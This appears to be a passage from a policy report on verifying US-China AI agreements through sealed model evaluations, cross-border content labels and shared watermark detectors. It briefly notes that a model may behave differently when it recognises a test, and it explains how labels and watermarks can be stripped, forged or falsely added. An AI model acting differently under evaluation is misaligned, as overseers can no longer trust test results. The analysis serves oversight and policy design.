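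The main attraction for rivals is that anyone can check the proof on their own computer, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. But in Wang's system the developer still runs the model and therefore sees the test questions. The system would suit a test with public questions much better than one whose questions must stay secret, such as a test about nerve agents.

### What the demonstrations cost

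In 2024, the British institute, Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined tried a small sealed test with GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, and five rows of biology data. Two years later, Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on secret questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions belonged to MLCommons, an industry body that writes benchmarks, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, scored the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own private questions on the model.

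Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 in an enclave on ordinary processors. Their system cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on an unprotected AI chip. Most of the 48-fold difference came from using ordinary processors, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) timed an existing zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, and proposed a faster alternative. The developer commits to all the model's internal calculations, and the checker then inspects a random path from the output back to the input. This check takes milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

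| Demonstration | Model | Cost or delay | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues: enclave on ordinary processors | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 110 times slower than an AI chip | Too slow for large models |
| Trask and colleagues: enclave with an AI chip | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Under 5 per cent more computing | One chip only; some code remained hidden |
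| Anchuri and colleagues: timing of zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 to check | Slow for a long test |
| Anchuri and colleagues: spot check | Llama 2, 7 billion | 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check | Exposes part of the model; a clever forgery might pass |
| Wang: zero-knowledge proof | Parts of DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 57 hours to prove one multiplication | No total time for a complete answer |

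At one proof per question, zkLLM would need about 54 hours for a 500-question test of a seven-billion-parameter model. Enclaves are therefore the only one of these methods that could plausibly keep both the weights and the questions secret in a full test soon. The 5 per cent figure comes from earlier work by Nvidia. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Frontier models also need many chips working together, and nobody in these demonstrations sealed a system that large.

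### Ways a signed result can mislead

A validly signed test result can still mislead, because a developer could test one model and then offer the public a more dangerous one. Schnabl and colleagues would prevent this by running the public service in an enclave too. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the signed test result and does not start if they differ. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, uses open-source server software that hashes the weights it has loaded, which links a secret model to its benchmark score.

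But the hash changes with every small update, so a treaty would need a rule on when a developer must repeat the test. Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave to compress a model and sign a statement that the smaller version came from the original, but this does not prove that the smaller version is equally safe. A developer could also change the instructions or filters around a model without changing its weights, so the hash should cover all three.

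Cryptography alone cannot find a second model that a developer never declared. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring equipment in some data centres cannot reveal what happens in others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest adding whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These methods need less new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the hidden model and how loyal those people are.

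Hardware is probably the biggest obstacle to sealed tests between the United States and China. The Google test used chips from Intel and Nvidia, and Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the attestation. AVERI accepted that arrangement, but a Chinese institute would have good reason to refuse it. Fudan University reports that Chinese concern about tampering and hidden backdoors grew after American rules in January 2026 required certain Nvidia chips to pass through the United States for testing before export to China. American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of a sealed test on Chinese chips.

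The two sides could run the same test on an American and a Chinese system and accept the result only if the two systems' outputs matched. This would make forgery harder but leaks easier, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. Suppose each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that both are compromised, which forging a result would require, is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one can leak the secrets is 19 per cent. Using two systems would therefore suit a test of arithmetic or fraud better than a test of biological weapons.

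Another remedy is a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the parties would need confidence in every company in the chip supply chain, which could take years of joint work. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides guard small clusters and inspect devices that record traffic between AI chips. No complete solution exists yet. The devices could work with existing chips, but much of the technology still needs building or serious testing.

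The questions can also leak. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. Even an honest company can accidentally save a tester's questions and later train on them. A sealed test reduces this risk, but some risk remained in the Google trial because some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect. Testers should keep unused questions in reserve and replace any that may have leaked. If a model does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, its developer may have trained on the old ones.

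Information can leak from the developer's side too. Daley warns that a series of test reports could reveal how often a laboratory completes new models, especially if a rival combines the reports with satellite images and hiring data. An agreement could limit the number of tests and require reports to be published on fixed dates, but a determined intelligence service would still learn something.

A developer can also pass by testing weakly. A protected chip will sign a score whether the test allowed one attempt per task or a hundred. The signed program can record the number of attempts, the token limit and the tools, which would help an institute prove that it had made the agreed effort. This record would not show whether the people who prepared the prompts were skilled, so the tester should be able to supply its own prompts.

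Developers can also run many tests and report only the best result. According to Trask and colleagues, one frontier laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, then published the top scorer. If 27 versions all gave unsafe answers 17 per cent of the time, and each faced a different set of 500 prompts, the best would typically show a rate between 13 and 14 per cent by luck alone. Recording every test in a public log before it starts would make any missing result obvious.

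A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and no seal or signature can prevent that.

### A joint experiment for AI

A first US-China trial on models with published weights could also try out sealed testing. Each side would write hidden questions and run the same model on them twice, once on a sealed machine that the other side supplied and once on its own computers. The two scores should roughly match, so a large difference would point to a fault in the sealed system or attempted tampering. A leak would expose only the questions, which could be harmless ones written for the trial.

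The two runs will not match word for word, because small differences between chips can change a model's output. The institutes would first have to measure how much scores vary between honest runs. They should also invite specialists to attack the system, for example by altering the score or copying out the questions. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes similar work under way in 2026. Amodo is building a trial system to check AI work on Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs another test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies have an interest in promoting the field, but publishing the failures makes Lucid's trial more useful.

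Daley also recommends joint technical testing before governments fix their treaty positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades preparing methods for what later became a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and AI developers will not wait that long. Short trials, repeated when the chips or models change, would be more useful than one large experiment.

The governments would still have to decide how much error they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. American and Chinese officials should agree on a standard before an AI trial begins, because otherwise a government that dislikes the result can demand a stricter standard afterwards.

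## Making one country's label readable in another

Content labels expose few secrets, but each government has picked its own format. A video that complies with the law in Shanghai can reach Paris without any mark that a French platform's software checks for. When China's rules took effect, *China*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, noted that countries shared some ideas about labelling but had no unified standards.

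### China's labels

China's labelling measures, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), set out who must label what, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the standard in full.

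The form of the explicit (visible or audible) label depends on the medium.

| Medium | Form | Place and size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words meaning "AI-generated", or a superscript "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner; letters at least 5 per cent of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code | Beginning, end or middle |
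| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames for at least 2 seconds; letters at least 5 per cent of the shortest side |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame |
| Chatbot or similar screen | Words that stay on display | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen |

Services must add this label where their output could confuse the public. This rule covers chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps and video generators. A user can ask for a file without the label, but the service must then make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content, and keep a log for at least six months.

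The implicit label is compulsory for every AI-made file. It is a line of text headed "AIGC" (AI-generated content) with seven fields:

- **Label** is 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be, and 3 if someone suspects it is.
- **ContentProducer** gives the name or code of the service that generated the content.
- **ProduceID** is a unique number that the service gives the content.
- **ReservedCode1** is an optional space for the service's security data, such as a digital signature.
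- **ContentPropagator** gives the name or code of the platform that distributed the content.
- **PropagateID** is the platform's own number for it.
- **ReservedCode2** is an optional space for the platform's security data.

When a generating service first writes the line, it copies its own name and number into the two platform fields. A foreign reader could easily take this to mean that the service had already published the video. The file may also hold only one copy of the line, which has room for one platform, so the line cannot show that a video has passed through several.

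Platforms must check uploads and sort AI content into three grades, which Inside Privacy (2025) calls confirmed, possible and suspected. Content is confirmed if the platform finds an implicit label, possible if it finds no such label but the uploader says the content is AI-made, and suspected if it finds only a visible label or other traces of AI. In each case the platform puts a notice beside the content and writes the grade, its own name and a content number into the metadata.

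This ranking is a little odd. A video whose maker says it was made with AI gets a weaker notice than a file with an AIGC line in its metadata, even though anyone with a metadata editor could have added that line.

App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate AI content and, if so, check their labelling documents. Users must declare AI content when they publish it. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so.

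### C2PA and the IPTC field

Many Western companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Its main difference from the Chinese label is that every record has a digital signature. The process has four steps:

1. The AI service writes a set of statements about the file, such as which program created it.
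2. It calculates a hash of the file, the same kind of short code that identifies a model's weights in a sealed test.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. The signed bundle, called a manifest, goes into the file with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A platform or viewer recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks up the certificate's issuer on a trust list of approved issuers.

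The check can fail in different ways. If the hash does not match, the file has changed since the service signed it. If the issuer is not on the trust list, the file may be intact, but the signer could be anybody. If there is no manifest, the check reveals nothing. A successful check shows who made the statements and that the file hasn't changed, but the statements may still be false because a signer can lie.

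An editing program that supports C2PA adds a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it. The file can therefore carry its whole history, which China's single-line label cannot hold.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a simpler field called Digital Source Type. Its values distinguish media created with generative AI, media edited with it, and media captured with a camera. IPTC lists Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google among the field's users. The field is the obvious candidate for a common "made by AI" field because it can be stored unsigned in ordinary metadata or inside a signed C2PA manifest.

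### Article 50 and its code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between providers, which offer AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark AI output so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, and when some text on matters of public interest is AI-written, and they cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to do this.

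The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which experts finished in June. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two hidden marks on most images, audio and video, digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Providers must also try to keep any metadata marks on files that users submit, and must forbid customers to tamper with marks.

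The code does not name a metadata format. IPTC (2026) argues that only C2PA meets the code's requirements, and reads the passage on richer metadata as also encouraging its use. A Chinese company could in theory offer another signed format, but it would have to persuade European regulators that other companies' software could read it.

The code requires visible labels to have the capital letters "AI" as their main element, unless a national language law rules out English. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start, in English or the language of the recording, or a recognisable sound that the deployer has explained to the public. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that when the EU tested icons in several member states, people noticed and understood them much better if they included a word such as "modified".

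### India and California

India's amended rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require a prominent label on synthetic media. Where technically feasible, the file must also carry permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points to the tool that made it. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take steps to check the answer.

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI services with more than a million monthly users. Since August 2026, these services have had to include a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. From January 2027, large platforms must also read provenance data that follows a widely used standard, show users what it contains, and avoid knowingly removing it. The EU only encourages platforms to keep such data, so for now California's law may do more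 than the EU's rules to preserve European labels.

### The fields side by side

The table compares the main items that software would have to translate.

| Information | China | C2PA with the IPTC field | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI status | Label: yes, possible or suspected | Created with AI, edited with AI, or neither | Required |
| Service that made it | ContentProducer | Statements about the program, plus the signer's certificate | System and company names encouraged |
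| Number for this item | ProduceID | An identifier for the manifest | Not required |
| Platform that distributed it | ContentPropagator and PropagateID | No fixed field, but a platform can add its own manifest | Not required |
| Protection against tampering | Optional | Signature and hash required | Signature required |
| Time | No field | Time-stamp possible | Required if the system knows the time |
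| Editing history | No field | Earlier manifests and a list of actions | Encouraged |
| User's name | No field | Optional | Discouraged unless strictly necessary or the user asks |

The first row is the most important, and its two fields are not equivalent. The Chinese field grades how sure someone is that AI was involved, while the IPTC field describes what the AI did. Software converting from IPTC to the Chinese format would give Label 1 to both a wholly invented video and a real interview in which an editor used AI to remove a lamp post. A program reading only the Chinese line could not distinguish the two later.

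The tampering row is nearly as important. China's standard gives a 40-character code as an example of what a service might put in ReservedCode1. That is the length of a 160-bit hash and is too short for an ordinary digital signature. If the hash is made without a secret key, a forger can change the label and calculate a new hash. China lets services store something stronger there, but a European platform has no common method for checking it.

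### How often labels survive

The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the best account of compliance there, examined the first ten months and found that business models shaped the labels almost as much as the law did. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina put visible marks on free output and removed them for paying customers. Its overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, left visible marks off by default, and people in China could reach it through a VPN.

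In early June 2026, after several enforcement campaigns, many obviously AI-made videos on WeChat and the social platform Rednote still had no label. Platforms also kept wrongly flagging some digital artists' pictures as AI-made, so those artists were broadcasting themselves at work to prove that they had not used AI.

OCPL compares the 960,000 problem items removed in one two-month campaign with the 130 million videos that people in China upload every day. The comparison is hard to interpret because most of those uploads are presumably not AI-made and the campaign also covered other kinds of content. A useful figure would be the share of AI-made uploads that are correctly labelled. China has set no target for that share, and the European code sets no numerical threshold for detection errors.

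Metadata can disappear even before a platform strips it, for example when someone converts the file or exports it from an editing program. Outside China, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight large social apps in October 2025, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. The test was very small, with only one video, and took place before the duties in Europe and California took effect. But the result suggests that getting platforms to read and keep labels is at least as urgent as getting AI services to add them.

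Signing a code is also weaker evidence than labelling a file. The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations had signed the European code's section for providers by 18 November 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Kuaishou, which run some of China's main video generators, were not on the list. If they offer those services in the EU, they must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that their marks are good enough.

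### From a Chinese service to a European platform

A student in Chengdu might use a Chinese app to make a 20-second video of a flood in the Paris Metro, then post it on a European platform for fun.

The app writes an AIGC line with Label 1 and puts "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in a corner for the first two seconds. When the student uploads the file, the platform's software looks for a C2PA manifest or an IPTC value. It finds neither and ignores the AIGC line, which identifies the video as AI-generated in plain text. The platform then converts the video to several sizes and may discard the metadata. Anyone who starts watching after the first two seconds sees the flood without a label.

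A suspicious viewer might try the detection tools that OpenAI and Google must offer under the code. Each company's tool looks for marks from its own systems, so neither would find anything. The viewer could easily take that as evidence that the flood was real.

Article 50 of the AI Act probably doesn't require anyone in this chain to label the video. A person who posts a deepfake on social media in a private capacity is outside the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also say that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if it does not offer its system there. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. The largest platforms must also reduce risks under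 the Digital Services Act. If an advertising agency in Chengdu had made the video for French customers, it would have had to disclose that it was a deepfake.

The smallest technical fix is for the European platform to read the AIGC line before it converts the file. The format is public, so the platform needs no permission, and the change would also work for the many Chinese files already in circulation. Alternatively, Chinese services could write the IPTC value as well, which for images would take roughly one extra line. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025), the Chinese committee's main method puts the AIGC fields in XMP, a widely used metadata format that can also carry IPTC fields.

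The Chinese standard allows the visible label to say either "AI" or the Chinese words for "artificial intelligence", which few Europeans can read. Services could solve this at no extra cost by always using "AI". A two-second label at the start may still be too short for a professional deployer in Europe. Under the EU guidelines, a single notice at the beginning may not be enough when people can miss the beginning, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

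### From a European service to a Chinese platform

Now suppose a furniture company in Munich makes an advertisement with an AI presenter. It uses a German service that follows the EU code, then posts the advertisement on a Chinese platform. This file has much better evidence attached: a signed manifest, a watermark and a visible "AI" icon.

The Chinese platform's software finds no AIGC line. If the company declares the advertisement as AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it *may* be AI-made and writes Label 2. If the company forgets to declare it, the software might detect the icon and write Label 3. In neither case does the platform tell Chinese viewers that the presenter is definitely artificial, although the German service had stated this outright.

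The platform's label also damages the European one. Chinese platforms must write their own details into the metadata, which normally changes the file's hash. If someone downloads the advertisement and reposts it in Europe, a C2PA checker will report that the file has changed since the German service signed it. The report is accurate, but people may read it as a warning of forgery.

Guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, may be enough to solve the first problem. It would tell platforms to treat a valid manifest with an AI source type as an implicit label, and so as confirmed AI content. The measures define an implicit label broadly, as a technical mark in the file data that users do not easily notice. The national standard is stricter about the format, so it might need an amendment.

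For the second problem, the platform could keep the German manifest and add its own, signed with its own certificate. A European checker would then see that the German service made the advertisement and that the Chinese platform later changed the metadata. An AI company that sells in both markets can avoid part of this problem by writing the AIGC line before it signs the file, because adding the line afterwards would break its own signature.

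### Choosing a repair

The easiest fix is a common field, which needs no institution. China and the EU could each publish a notice telling platforms to recognise both Label 1 and the IPTC values for AI-made content. American platforms could recognise both voluntarily.

Its weakness is that anyone can add or remove an unsigned field. Removing it helps a forger pass off a fake as real, which is the usual worry, but adding it can do just as much harm. Someone who wants to discredit genuine footage of police beating a protester could insert "made by AI" and let platforms spread the false label. Chinese law forbids forging labels, but it offers little protection if the forger works for a government.

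A translation table would carry more information than a common field, but it should leave some values untranslated. Label 1 can become a general "AI-made" notice. Label 2 often means that the uploader declared the content AI-made, and a foreign platform could say so. Label 3 marks a suspicion and should not be translated into a statement of fact. Otherwise, a painting that Rednote's software wrongly suspected would be labelled AI-made abroad, where nobody at Rednote could correct it.

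Mutual acceptance of certificates is the strongest fix, because it would let a platform check who wrote a foreign label, but it is also the hardest to negotiate. An industry coalition with many American members runs the C2PA trust list, and Chinese regulators may not want it to decide which Chinese companies are trustworthy. European and American platforms will have doubts about an issuer controlled by the Chinese state, because it could certify a fake video of a naval clash as a real camera recording.

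The two sides could start by recognising each other's certificates only when an AI service signs a statement about its own output, not when a camera maker vouches for a recording. Platforms should then name the source, with a notice such as "Dreamina states that it generated this video", so that viewers would know which service was responsible if it signed genuine footage as its own work.

The common field should come first. Most people who make a silly video of a flood are not trying to deceive anyone, and their labels currently disappear only because the other country's software doesn't check for them. The field will not stop someone who is determined to deceive.

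### Labels that can identify a user

ProduceID can lead to the person who made the content, though none of the seven Chinese fields names that person. The AI service assigns the number and can link it to an account, and Chinese law generally requires people to register online accounts under their real identity. When a user asks for a file without a visible label, the six-month log must include information about who received it, according to the Chinese text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The measures also direct services to share label information to help combat crime. An official at the regulator said that one aim was to establish "who generated it". This may refer only to the company, but the company's records could identify the user.

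Suppose a woman in Guangzhou makes a satirical video of a local official with a Chinese app and posts it anonymously on a European platform. If the platform follows the Commission's advice and preserves the marks, it publishes her ProduceID with the video. Chinese police could then read the number and ask the app's owner whose account it belonged to. If the platform carelessly stripped all metadata instead, they could not trace her this way. A treaty that simply required platforms to keep every label intact could therefore put people in danger.

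A serious argument for the number is that, if a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings, it may be the quickest way to find the account that made the recording. California's law also requires a unique identifier, so the dispute isn't simply between an authoritarian government and democratic ones.

A shared field containing only the AI status and the name of the service, and nothing that identifies the item or the user, would deal with much of the problem. A European platform that received a Chinese file would copy those two facts into its own label and delete ProduceID. China could keep the full AIGC line on its own platforms, so it would not have to change its domestic law.

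Signatures complicate this, because deleting part of a signed record can make the rest fail the check. The EU code (Bontcheva and colleagues) encourages providers to store any personal information separately from the AI label. If a service signs the two parts separately, a platform can remove the personal information without invalidating the label. C2PA also has a procedure for removing certain statements from an earlier manifest and recording the removal.

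Even then, the label's time-stamp may reveal more than it seems to. If a service makes 10 million videos a day, a time-stamp that gives only the date leaves 10 million candidates, but one that is exact to the second leaves about 116. The EU code requires a time-stamp from systems that know the time. The date alone would be enough for the shared field.

A service that keeps copies of everything it makes could also recognise the video from its content, without a label. The EU code makes such records optional, requires companies to limit how long they keep them, and creates no general duty to store users' prompts. A government that can order a company to hand over its records could still trace many of that company's users. The shared field would mainly stop foreign platforms from publishing the number. Police who needed the number for a fraud case could ask the service directly, with evidence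 of the crime.

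## Sharing watermark detectors and living with their errors

If the Chengdu student's flood video carried a watermark, the watermark could survive even if a platform stripped the metadata, but a French platform would need the right company's detector to find it. Two rival states that want to read each other's watermarks must agree on who runs the detectors and how anyone may use the results, given that they are sometimes wrong.

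### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one partly at random, favouring those with high scores. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a pattern in these choices:

1. A program runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random. The calculation can include a secret key.
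2. The program uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It slightly raises the score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token as usual, and the program makes new lists for the one after.

Readers should notice nothing, because the lists keep changing and there is usually more than one good word. A detector with the same hash function and key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. It then calculates:

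z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green tokens. A person who has never seen the lists would use about γT green tokens by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. In a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary on the green list, about 100 tokens would be green by chance. If the detector counts 130, z is about 4.2.

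Kirchenbauer and colleagues treated a score above 4 as a detection. In theory, unmarked text should score that high only about 3 times in 100,000. They tested the method on 200-token passages of news-style text from a small model. The detector flagged 98.4 per cent of the passages, which had about 160 green tokens on average.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, as in the example above, a 50-token passage scores only 2.1. The EU code requires marks only on text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

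Predictable text is also hard to mark. After "Barack", a model will nearly always write "Obama", whichever list that token is on. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that, for the same reason, exact facts and computer code leave little room for a mark. A forged government notice made up of stock phrases could therefore be harder to detect than a short story of the same length.

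The figure of 3 in 100,000 also depends on assumptions that real writing can violate. Each time a person repeats a green phrase, the score rises, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors using z-scores give more false positives in practice than theory predicts. Two governments should therefore measure the error rate on real Chinese and English texts before relying on it.

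### SynthID and its spread

Google's watermarking system, SynthID, uses a different method for each medium. The text version, like the green-list scheme, works while the model is writing. It calculates scores from secret numbers, ideally 20 to 30 of them, and uses those scores to choose between likely words. Anthropic adapted this method for Claude, while OpenAI built its own system, textGrain. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing textGrain first for users in the EU, while Anthropic marks text from its new models worldwide.

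SynthID marks an image after a model has made it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google trained, an encoder that makes tiny changes across the pixels and a decoder that looks for them. The encoder fits each mark to its image, which makes the mark harder to copy onto another image. Because it works after generation, the encoder can mark images from any model, so Google can offer it to other companies. In audio, the mark is in the sound's frequencies. For video and audio, the detector can also show which segments carry a mark.

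Google's image watermark can hold a short message, or payload. The version for partner companies holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Google can use the payload to tell its partners apart, but 33 bits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a unique number. A shared watermark could therefore identify users as China's ProduceID does, but invisibly. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* states that Claude's watermark carries no identifying information. An agreement should require the same of any watermark that crosses borders.

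Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio since 2023, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026 it opened its detector website to the public. The detector recognises watermarks on media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow soon. The AI voice company ElevenLabs has also agreed to adopt SynthID, but none of these companies is Chinese.

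### How well the marks survive

Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind watermarked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 everyday ways, such as compressing them, rotating them or adding a logo. They set the detectors to flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked images by mistake. SynthID's partner version caught 99.98 per cent of the marked images when the strength of each change varied at random, and 99.72 per cent when every change was at its most severe. The best competing system caught 90.6 and 83.4 per cent. In the hardest test, which combined severe changes, SynthID caught 98.1 per cent and the runner-up 56 per cent.

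These are excellent results, but they come from Google's own tests and mostly cover pictures in ordinary use rather than attacks by a determined forger. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, and they aim instead to make attacks slow and expensive. Google has published no accuracy figures for the public website, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

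The payload is harder to recover than the mark is to detect. Under the severe combinations, the decoder read only 89 per cent of the bits correctly, or about 14 errors in a 136-bit message before error correction. A platform may therefore be able to detect a SynthID mark in an image but not identify which company's service added it.

Other systems have been less reliable. In July, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed cropped copies of images from Meta's own AI, according to Constantin. OpenAI's text detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text. That rate drops to 17 per cent if someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

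That is far below what Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated for the strictest version of their scheme, in which the model never uses a red token. A 1,000-token text would still score about 6.3 after the most damaging possible changes to 200 of its tokens. But the strict version stops a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is on the red list. Companies won't accept that loss of quality, so they use gentler marks that are easier to weaken by editing.

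Translation is a particular problem between countries. It replaces a text's words, so a watermark in English text is unlikely to survive translation into Chinese. Translating with AI can also add a watermark to human writing. Axios points out that a press release drafted by a person could acquire Claude's watermark if the company used Claude only to translate it or tidy it up.

### When most flags are wrong

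A detector's error rate does not show how many of its flags are correct. That also depends on how common AI-made items are:

share of flags that are correct = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the share of items that are AI-made, d is the share of AI-made items the detector catches, and f is the share of other items it wrongly flags.

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other items, and a platform runs it on a million items. If 10 per cent of them are AI-made, the detector correctly flags 90,000 and wrongly flags 9,000, so about 91 per cent of its flags are right. If only 1 per cent are AI-made, it correctly flags 9,000 and wrongly flags 9,900, so about 48 per cent of its flags are right.

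The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. The OpenAI rows assume that all the AI-made text carries OpenAI's mark and is about 200 tokens long.

| Detector | Correct flags if 10 per cent of items are AI-made | Correct flags if 1 per cent are |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 per cent, wrongly flags 1 per cent | 91 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Catches 90 per cent, wrongly flags 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |
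| OpenAI text, unedited | 90 per cent | 45 per cent |
| OpenAI text, a quarter of words changed | 65 per cent | 15 per cent |

Cutting false flags raises the share of correct flags much more here than catching the last few AI items. With the first detector, raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would lift that share in the right-hand column only from 48 to 50 per cent. Brookings, the American think tank, considers even a 1 per cent false-positive rate too high for many uses, including spam detection and education. It would also be far too high for Chinese social media. If nearly all of the 130 million videos that people upload there each day were unmarked, a 1 per cent rate would produce about 1.3 million wrong flags daily, and even a 0.1 per cent rate would produce about 130,000.

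A clean result is weak evidence too. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of a million items are AI-made. If half of the AI-made items came from models that add no mark, the detector would miss about 55,000 of them, and a clean result would lower the chance that an item was AI-made only from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Watermarks still have a large advantage over software that tries to identify AI text by its style. Goedecke points out that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark by accident.

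### Who should hold the detector

If one company keeps the key and the detector to itself, everyone else has to trust the results it reports. A Chinese regulator could partly check Google's honesty by making images with Google's tools, mixing them with ordinary photographs and seeing whether Google correctly identified which were which. But Google could answer many such tests correctly and still lie about a video that mattered to Washington.

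Publishing the detector removes that need for trust, but it lets forgers practise against it in private for as long as they like. The danger is greater for text, because anyone with the key that detects a mark can also use it to add one. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* tells developers to keep their settings private for this reason. With OpenAI's key, a hostile government could rewrite a genuine leaked memo so that it carried OpenAI's mark, then dismiss the memo as AI-made. Gowal and colleagues hope that cryptographic signatures inside future marks will let anyone verify them. A public detector could then recognise a mark without containing the secret needed to forge one, though it could still help people remove marks.

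Most companies have chosen a query service, where users send in a file and get back a result. The company can limit how many files each user checks, which slows forgers down. The company also sees what its users are worried about. Suppose a video appears to show two warships colliding. If a Chinese defence official uploads it to Google's website, an American company learns which footage Beijing is investigating, perhaps before Beijing has commented publicly. The official would also have to sign in with an account from Google, OpenAI or Apple. Google deletes the upload once it has a result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours, Rijo reports, and its terms ban bulk checks by software. A regulator would therefore need special permission to test the detector properly.

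The two governments could choose among three ways of sharing detectors.

| Arrangement | How a platform checks a file | Who could misuse a key or detector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral operator | It sends the file to one body that holds every detector | The operator's staff, or anyone who breaks in | One leak could ruin every company's mark |
| Separate national detectors | It uses copies held by its own government | Officials in either country | Each state could forge the other country's marks |
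| Shared registry | It looks up the companies' detectors and queries them | Each company, for its own mark | Companies see the queries, and false flags add up |

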